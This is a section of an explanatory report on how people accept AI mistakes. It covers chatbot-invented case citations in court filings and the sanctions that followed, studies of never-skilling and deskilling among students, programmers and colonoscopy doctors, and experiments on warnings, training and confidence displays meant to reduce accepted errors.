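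## Invented citations in court filings

Unlike health advice from a chatbot, a document filed in court goes to an opponent and a judge. If the document cites a case that a chatbot invented and either of them looks it up, a public decision may describe the mistake and name the person who filed the document.

Hundreds of American lawyers have filed citations invented by a chatbot, although looking up a case takes only a few minutes and is part of their job. People without lawyers account for more of the known incidents, but that doesn't show which group accepts more of a chatbot's errors.

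### How a chatbot invents a case

A legal citation follows a fixed pattern. In "Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338", the names are the two sides, 15 is a volume number, F.3d is a series of published decisions and 1338 is the page where the case begins. A language model writes by predicting likely next words, and its training data contain many real citations, so it can fill this pattern with plausible surnames and numbers for a case that does not exist.

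In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate of invented citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, which is now out of date.

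Even a low rate matters in a document with many citations. If each citation has an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, a brief with 20 of them has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake. At 1.23%, the chance is still 22%.

A filer can check a citation by typing it into a legal database. One Canadian tribunal described this as "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free public database. The United States has no equally complete free service. Liu and colleagues found that CourtListener, a large free archive, returned nothing for 132 of the real citations in their test set. Someone without a paid subscription may therefore be unable to tell whether a case they can't find is fake or just missing from the archive, but they can still leave it out of the filing.

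Legal experience also helps people spot fakes. In one decision listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a federal court found no match for a citation in the paid database Westlaw. It also noticed that the docket number was too short for that district and that no judge there had the initials given, clues that few lay people would recognize.

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which lawyers in New York cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

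### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations. It held 712 cases in December 2025, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By 23 November 2026 the total had more than tripled to 2,334, according to Robert's (2026) *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

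The latest available breakdown by type of filer is from 12 October 2026, when the legal-data company Vaquill downloaded the database and counted the American entries.

| US entries, 12 October 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as experts and judges | about 20 | about 1% |
| Total | 1,492 | |

The shares of cases involving self-represented people and lawyers have barely changed in a year. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reports that in October 2025 the database had 160 American cases involving self-represented people (58%) and 114 involving lawyers (42%). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the shares at about 60% for self-represented people and 40% for lawyers in June 2026. The number of cases grew quickly in both groups. Lawyers had 14 entries for 2024,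 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to the October 2026 count.

The problem may now be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools.

Some of this fall may be temporary, because decisions take time to reach the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have come from earlier periods. The third-quarter figure may therefore still rise. Filers may also be making subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case for something it does not say, which an opponent can catch only by reading the decision.

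Charlotin states that the database does not cover all fake citations. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and the court discussed AI more than in passing. The database therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them.

### Why the counts give no error rate

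The number of entries depends on three things:

Entries = drafts with an invented case × share the filer fails to catch × share that leads to a recorded court decision

Only the second concerns how well people notice AI errors. In this example with invented numbers, self-represented people and lawyers each start with 3,000 drafts that contain a fake citation. The table shows two possibilities for lawyers, depending on how often courts write about their mistakes.

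| | Self-represented people | Lawyers, if courts often write about fakes | Lawyers, if courts rarely do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an invented case | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share the filer fails to catch | 60% | 25% | 80% |
| Filed with the invented case | 1,800 | 750 | 2,400 |
| Share that leads to a recorded decision | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Entries in the database | 900 | 600 | 600 |

Lawyers have 600 entries either way, but they could be much better than self-represented people at catching fakes or noticeably worse.

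The number of filings drafted with AI is also unknown, though two studies give partial estimates. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 200 federal complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) per year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. The sample mixes complaints by lawyers and by self-represented people, so it gives no separate rate for either group.

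Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied only people who sued without a lawyer, known in American courts as pro se plaintiffs. Among civil rights and certain other complaints that they wrote without a court template, the share with strong signs of AI writing was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. There is no matching figure for lawyers.

Neither study counted how many of the flagged complaints contained invented cases. Invented citations also appear in later motions and briefs, which neither study covered. A detector would miss a lawyer who uses a chatbot to find cases but writes the document themselves.

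Comparing the entries with all lawsuits doesn't solve the problem either. Shah and Levy found that people represented themselves in 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases. Self-represented people account for 59% of the American entries, which is roughly seven times as many per case as lawyers, but they may use AI far more often. The 16.8% also covers only federal courts, while about a third of the American entries in June came from state courts, where more people represent themselves.

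Chatbots may also give self-represented people more invented cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that lay users often describe their problem ambiguously or start from a mistaken idea of the law, which may lead a chatbot to invent more. If so, a lay person could be as careful as a lawyer and still file more invented cases.

It isn't clear whether lawyers' mistakes are more likely than other filers' to reach the database. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 48% of the closed cases with AI-flagged complaints ended before the defendant answered. A judge who dismisses a complaint that early may have no reason to mention its citations. Judges have more reason to write about lawyers' lapses because lawyers have professional duties, but lawyers may also know how to correct a mistake before a judge sees it.

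Pfefferkorn found that about 90% of the 129 law firms and other legal offices in the October 2025 sample were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers, while two firms had more than 1,000. Most American law practices are small, so this doesn't show that lawyers at small practices are more careless.

### A self-represented defendant and a large law firm

In a case brought by the school board of Powhatan County, Virginia, a self-represented defendant filed documents with 42 citations to legal authorities that did not exist. Nobody had checked the citations before filing. The court found that the fake citations made it difficult, and often impossible, to understand the defendant's arguments.

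According to Thomson Reuters, the court offered the defendant a chance to fix the filing because the defendant had no lawyer. The defendant instead argued that the court had "wrongly assumed" that AI had produced the citations. The failure to fix the filing is harder to blame on a lack of legal knowledge than the original error, because by then the court had pointed out the problem. The court rejected the defendant's request to strike its opinion from the record.

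The law firm Butler Snow had more safeguards. It had warned its lawyers about ChatGPT and required them to get approval before using it for legal research. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in Alabama, the firm was defending a former head of the state's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. One of its lawyers drafted two motions and sent them to a colleague for review. The colleague added citations from ChatGPT without getting approval or checking them, and the firm filed the motions.

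The invented citations were therefore added during the review meant to catch errors, and nobody checked the draft again. The prisoner's lawyers told the court that the cited cases did not seem to exist. In July 2025, the judge publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which regulates lawyers. The judge did not punish the firm, after finding that it had taken reasonable precautions.

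Like the Greek teachers who had the answers in front of them, these lawyers could easily have found the mistake but did not use what they knew. The Virginia defendant may have lacked both the knowledge and a good database.

Other firms have failed to review AI-assisted filings at all. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case from May 2025, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT, and neither of the responsible lawyers reviewed the document before filing it. According to Charlotin, the opponents showed that one cited case existed only in ChatGPT's output, and the penalty was $1,000. The firm had no AI policy until after the court demanded an explanation.

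Professionals may also use AI without choosing to. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior British prosecutor had cited an invented case, which was understood to have come from an AI answer during an internet search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which also attributes most such errors in the country's courts that year to people without legal qualifications.

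### Who pays for the mistake

The filer can save time by leaving the checking to other people. For example, looking up 42 cited cases at five minutes each would take three and a half hours. If the filer doesn't do it, the opponent's lawyer has to, which costs $1,400 at $400 an hour, and the judge's staff may then repeat the work. Fake cases also tend to take longer to check than real ones, because someone who can't find a case has to rule out a typing error or a gap in the database before concluding that it's fake.

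Courts sometimes make the filer pay these costs. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a case in which Arnold & Porter lawyers won a ruling for more than $66,000 against a self-represented litigant. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

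Clients can lose their lawyers over AI mistakes they had no part in. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after finding fictitious citations in three filings. In June 2026, another judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case because both had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

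People who represent themselves bear any damage to their case. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of AI-flagged complaints in closed cases, compared with 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations but succeeded no more often. This doesn't prove that AI harmed the litigants, since people with weaker cases may be more likely to use it, and some might not have managed to sue without it.

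Invented citations take court time away from other cases, and the court may repeat the error in its own decision. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the filer tried to correct a document by deleting the fake cases but left in the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up. Without the citations, a reader would have had less reason to suspect those statements, and a judge who relied on them could have repeated the error in a decision that others cite.

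### How judges treat lawyers and lay people

Judges usually punish lawyers more severely than people without legal training. The examples below are from Charlotin's database and from Vaquill's account of it.

| Filer | Court and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented | Federal court in Kansas, December 2025 | Warning |
| Self-represented | Federal court in Nevada, December 2025 | Admonishment |
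| Lawyer | Florida appeal court, December 2025 | Referral to the bar |
| Lawyer | Federal appeal court (Fifth Circuit), February 2026 | $2,500 |
| Lawyers | Federal appeal court (Ninth Circuit), June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before that court |

Of the 587 American entries for lawyers, 158 (27%) included a fine or an order to pay costs, with a median of $3,000, and 116 (20%) included a professional sanction. Bloomberg Law counted at least 24 self-represented people with financial penalties by early 2026. The database already had 160 American cases involving self-represented people in October 2025, so if Bloomberg Law's count was close to complete, at most about 15% of self-represented people received financial penalties, and probably a much smaller share.

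New York judges dealt with invented material in at least 13 cases over about a year, six of them involving self-represented people. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that the judges did not impose large fines on the non-lawyers. Non-lawyers are not bound by lawyers' professional rules, and judges must also consider whether heavy penalties would keep people who can't afford a lawyer out of court.

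This leniency has limits. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that invented citations are often only one of several reasons for a penalty, and that many of the self-represented people penalized are vexatious litigants, who repeatedly bring baseless claims.

Judges do not treat lawyers consistently either. After finding invented citations in one bankruptcy dispute, the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel only reminded the lawyer to take care. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* notes that a dissenting judge wanted a sanction like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

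Penalties also depend heavily on what people do after someone spots a fake citation. In the Fifth Circuit case in the table, the judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point about lawyers who did not disclose their use of AI when they asked to correct their filing. A large fine may therefore reflect an attempt to hide the mistake more than carelessness in accepting the AI's output.

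## Students and trainees who learn with AI

People who let AI do part of their work during training may not become as skilled as today's senior lawyers and doctors, many of whom learned their work before AI could do any of it. For example, a law clerk who lets a chatbot find the cases for every brief gets less practice in legal research, but may one day have to check other people's briefs.

*Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* names the harms this could do:

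| Name | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-skilling | A person doesn't develop a skill | A trainee who always starts from an AI's list of possible diagnoses can't draw one up alone |
| Deskilling | A person loses a skill they had | A doctor who is used to a computer marking growths in the bowel finds fewer without it |
| Mis-skilling | A person learns the AI's own mistake | A student keeps misreading one type of tissue sample as the AI did |

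Most of the evidence on learners comes from short experiments that test whether people can do the work alone afterwards, an ability they would need to check an AI's work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that such experiments have at most about a thousand participants, while the very large datasets on everyday AI use don't record what anyone learned.

### Learning the AI's mistake

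Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave 86 medical students a simple task with an AI that was sometimes wrong. The students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether images contained more dark or light cells. In one version, a sample with more dark cells was positive.

After practising on 12 samples, the students classified 60 more. A random half of the students had advice from a simulated AI, which was right about 50 of the samples but always wrong about the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Everyone then classified 25 new samples without advice. The students got no feedback in either round.

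| | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| First round: errors on 40/60 samples | 35% | 1% |
| Second round, no AI: errors on 40/60 samples | 26% | 1% |
| Second round, no AI: evenly split samples that students gave the AI's wrong label | 76% | 39% |
| Second round, no AI: errors on the other samples | 0% | 2% |

The AI's advice added 34 percentage points of error while it was on the screen and 25 points afterwards, so about three quarters of the effect persisted. The second round came straight after the first, so the experiment can't show how long the effect would last.

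The students seem to have picked up a rule from the AI. In the version described above, the AI's labels fit the rule that a sample is positive when dark cells make up at least 40% of it. A student who had learned that rule would also call an evenly split sample positive, even though the AI had never shown them one.

The students learned very little from accurate advice. On the samples that the AI had labelled correctly, the later error rate of students who had used it was only two percentage points lower than that of the others, because the others were already right 98% of the time. A harder task would better test whether students can learn from an accurate AI.

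The students may have had some reason to defer, since the instructions said the AI helped doctors detect the disease early. Advanced radiology residents mostly resisted an AI's wrong risk estimates, but this study used an invented disease and included no experienced doctors. Its results therefore can't show whether expertise also protects people from learning an AI's mistakes.

The students were also mostly unaware that the AI had misled them. Those who made more errors on the 40/60 samples in the first round rated the AI as more helpful (a correlation of .74).

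### Starting with or without ChatGPT

People who check an AI's work have to find faults that aren't marked. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, studied novices learning to do this with software requirements, which state what a program must do. Thirty-four computer engineering undergraduates inspected the requirements for two video games. About half of the requirements had a fault, such as a vague term like "user-friendly" or a number that contradicted another requirement.

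Each student did one inspection with ChatGPT and one without, a week apart. With ChatGPT, their average score was about 8% lower on a measure that counts both missed faults and false alarms, and they were no faster. The uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlap, so this is fairly weak evidence that ChatGPT made the inspections worse.

The order of the sessions also seemed to matter. Half the students used ChatGPT only in the first session, and half only in the second. Both groups did better the second time, as people usually do with practice, but those who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12%, compared with about 7% for those who started with it (the paper also gives this as 6%). These estimates adjust for whether students had ChatGPT in each session.

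Broccia and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT early cut short the thinking through which novices learn what to look for. Students who decide for themselves whether "user-friendly" is too vague develop judgement they can apply later, with or without ChatGPT, and they develop less of it when ChatGPT decides for them.

The experiment can't establish this firmly. With only 17 students in each group, those who started without ChatGPT may have been quicker learners. They had ChatGPT in their second session, so nobody measured how well they could inspect requirements alone after practising. A third session in which nobody had ChatGPT would have given a clearer answer.

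### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask GPT-4o for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

The programmers with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .39). Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

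The programmers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, 15 to 17 percentage points below those without it, and the gap was statistically significant. It is given as a range because the published figures differ slightly. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the research, gives the average without AI as 67% in its written summary and about 65% in a chart. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%, but describes it as 17%.

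The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how Trio code fails. They would need the same knowledge to notice faults in AI-written code, although the experiment did not test whether they could.

General experience did not make up for the missing practice. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior. At every level of experience, those without AI scored higher on average. A senior programmer can therefore still be a novice with the particular tool whose code they have to check.

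How people used the AI made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 programmers with AI into these groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
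| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. The seven who asked only about concepts were also among the faster ones, so learning did not have to slow them down.

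But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so skill may explain part of the difference, as with the consultants' working styles. The groups were also tiny, with the 86% coming from just two people. The programmers took the quiz minutes after coding, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

Newer coding tools can do far more of the work without being asked. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with them, because writing a question at least makes a programmer think about the problem.

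### Experienced doctors after AI arrives

The programmers had no skill with Trio to lose. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

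In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps during colonoscopies. They then used it only on some days, so researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after it was introduced.

| | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
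| With AI, in the three months after | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, the doctors found no adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found at least one.

But the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they had less time or were tired. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but patients can differ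 in other ways.

The results with AI give some reason to suspect such a change. AI usually raises the detection rate in randomized trials, yet these doctors found adenomas in a slightly smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become worse by more than the AI could make up for, or the patients or workload had changed.

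Most of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate without AI dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues also found bigger falls at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and acknowledged that this could be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matter most for preventing cancer, hardly changed.

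Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose it in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. A doctor used to having the AI mark polyps may search less carefully when it is off. A reminder to search carefully might fix that, but it can't help a trainee who never learned what a flat adenoma looks like.

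Sánchez found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided skill after using AI, but a Japanese study found no decline in detection without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI got better at finding them even without it, while the rest stayed about the same.

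This study is longer than the Polish one, but according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the research team included developers of the AI and none of the doctors were beginners. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that the doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. The overall detection rate, which counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one, may therefore be a poor measure of how well the doctors searched.

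Unlike an experienced doctor, a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier record of working without it for a hospital to compare their results with, so a missing skill may go unnoticed until the AI is switched off or makes a mistake. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial that raises this concern and the question of when, if ever, trainees should use the AI. The editorial accompanied a study of US veterans' hospitals in which the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after hospitals introduced the AI and barely changed at hospitals without it. Withholding the AI from trainees could therefore mean missing adenomas in the patients they treat while learning.

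### Hints, tutors and a first attempt alone

Learners may be able to avoid much of this harm if the AI helps them solve a problem instead of solving it for them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people practised fractions either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three problems to solve alone. In the best-controlled experiment (585 people analysed), those who had practised with AI solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for those who had practised alone.

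An earlier version found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it was probably inflated. The researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems. This removed many weak participants from the group without AI, while weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers.

In the larger experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the problems when they later worked without it. The 27% who had used it for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised without AI. The two groups had scored about equally on a test beforehand, so initial skill is less likely to explain the gap than in the programming study. But people who ask for hints may be keener to learn, and nobody earned more for correct answers.

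Giving people different versions of the AI is a stronger test. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked alone. A version designed to guide students through the problems reduced this harm but did not remove it. AI companies now offer learning modes based on a similar idea, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode.

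Another approach is to delay the AI's help. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that trainee doctors should work out their own list of possible diagnoses before seeing the AI's, because otherwise they practise comparing lists but not making them.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, 124 adults used logical clues to put six objects in order. Some could pay for an AI to reveal the correct position of one object at a time, at either a low or a high price. Everyone solved puzzles without AI before and after this stage.

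| Help available in the middle stage | Improvement, in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| High-priced | 1.66 |
| Low-priced | 1.32 |

The pattern suggests that easier access to help leads to less learning, but the differences are not statistically significant by the usual standard. By the end, the groups were about equally accurate, and those who had been offered low-priced help were slower. People improved more if they had spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help, but the number of requests made no clear difference. Because they chose when to ask, this doesn't prove that making people wait would help them learn.

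Skilled people may be better at using AI without giving up practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite competitions. The study's explanation is that competitions that ban AI select for people who use it to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

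Practising alone first may not stop people from learning an AI's mistakes. The medical students in the experiment by Vicente and colleagues practised the right rule before they saw any advice, and many still picked up the AI's error. They never found out which of their answers were wrong, so they had no chance to correct the error.

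## Which safeguards reduce accepted errors, and for whom

Telling people to check an AI's answers is easy, but it rarely makes them catch more of its mistakes. Training people on how automated systems mislead them has worked better, and so has having the person and the AI judge a case separately. Few experiments have tested the same safeguard on both novices and experts, so it is often unclear which group benefits more.

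### Instructions and warnings

In Skitka's second cockpit experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that gave six wrong directives. In their briefing, some were told that they could check directives against the gauges and map, and others that they must. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Briefing | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
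|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with the two errors explained | 2.59 |

The third briefing cut commission errors by about a third. The order to check made no significant difference by itself, and neither did the word "Verify" next to each directive. None of the briefings significantly reduced omission errors, probably because nothing prompts a check when the aid misses an event.

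Such instructions can fail with professionals too. In a 2001 experiment with 48 pilots by Mosier and others, instructions to verify the automation had no effect, even though the pilots knew how to read the instruments.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings on 616 non-experts in three experiments. Participants did the cell-sorting task from the earlier study with medical students, in which the AI is always wrong about one type of sample. In the first experiment, some participants were told what percentage of the AI's recommendations were right or wrong. In the other two, some read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

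| Errors on the type of sample the AI got wrong | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told that 20% of its advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told that 80% of its advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
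| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

While the AI was on, the general warning reduced errors by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment but only 3 in the third, which used almost the same procedure. The average reduction, weighted by the number of participants, was about 8 points. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors as those who never had the AI.

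Vicente and Matute recommend stating the AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. Their results support this only weakly, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant.

They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people once the AI was off. Of the two groups, only the unwarned one then differed significantly from participants who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment alone doesn't establish that the warning helped.

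In the first experiment, people who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 17%, yet they accepted the most errors; a person can know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still not know which answers to reject.

The warnings did no visible harm in this task, since nearly everyone classified the other samples correctly with or without them. In a task where people needed the AI's help, a warning might also lead them to reject good advice.

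### Practice with an AI's failures

People can also learn about an automated system's mistakes by encountering them in practice. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and others, engineering students who had experienced an aid's failures during training checked its advice more than students who had only heard that it could fail. But checking more doesn't necessarily reduce accepted errors, because a person may check the wrong thing or misread it.

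Another approach is to teach people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Mozannar and others found that this did not make people more accurate at answering test questions with a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, reused the earlier study's questions and lessons but measured whether people could predict the model's failures.

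Eighteen of the 20 participants did better after the lesson. The average gain was 20 percentage points for those without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for the rest, so the lesson seems to have helped people who knew less about AI the most. But the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They also saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and the study had no control group, so some of the gain could come from practice.

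The lessons sometimes misled people. Participants' accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied a lesson where it didn't fit. Someone who correctly predicts that the model will fail may still be unable to answer the question, which could explain why the earlier study found no gain in accuracy.

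Teaching users where a model tends to fail may help less as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%. Both models are now old, but if a newer model's errors are rarer and more scattered, a short list of topics to avoid will cover few of them.

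### Responsibility, stakes and a second person

Students who felt that the cockpit aid had taken over responsibility for the instruments made more errors, which suggests that making people responsible could reduce errors. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and others, students made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable for accuracy.

But making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in Mosier, Skitka and Heers's 1998 experiment with the false fire warning. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Airline pilots already answer for their decisions every day, so an experimenter's reminder may add little.

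Higher stakes help somewhat. In an experiment with 853 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, or about 13 when the stakes were higher. But whatever the stakes, the advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by about 33 percentage points. People who adopt a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know" have no obvious reason to look for help.

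Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's crew experiment, where pairs did no better than students working alone. According to the published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, the pairs also missed just as many unannounced events. Both students in a pair saw the same directives, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. A busy colleague asked to take a quick look at an AI-written report works under much the same conditions.

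### Confidence displays and explanations

Unlike a general warning, a confidence display can show users which answers most need checking. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested such a display with instructor pilots who had an aid for dealing with ice. Pilots who could see the aid's current confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. All the pilots were experienced, so the study doesn't show whether the display would help novices.

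Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases. It marks 80 cases as high confidence and gets 76 of them right, and it gets 14 of the other 20 right. A person who checks only those 20 will look at six of the AI's ten errors. The other four are labeled high confidence, which may make them harder to catch than if they had no label.

Jackson and colleagues found one study in which showing doctors the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall but made them less accurate when the AI was highly certain.

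An explanation gives the user something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Of the 13 studies in the review that tested how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse. Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice in three studies, but made them trust wrong advice less in two others.

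The effort of checking may explain some of this inconsistency. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A lawyer can compare a quotation with the original judgment in a minute, but may need a day to check an argument about how twenty judgments fit together.

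Expertise should make an explanation easier to check. In one study in the review by Jackson and colleagues, explanations did help experts but not nonexperts when the AI was uncertain. But in another study, the experts who found explanations useful did worse with them. Asking professionals whether they find an explanation useful is therefore a poor way to tell whether it helps them.

An AI can also withhold its advice on some questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared this with an AI that always gave advice, and measured how often people accepted the AI's help when their own first answer was wrong. At the start, experts in both groups accepted it about 61% of the time. Acceptance then declined over time among experts whose AI always gave advice, but not among those whose AI sometimes withheld it. Non-experts showed no significant effect.

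The estimate for experts is imprecise and just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. It also concerns helpful advice, so abstention seems more likely to help experts who ignore good AI advice than people who accept an AI's mistakes.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

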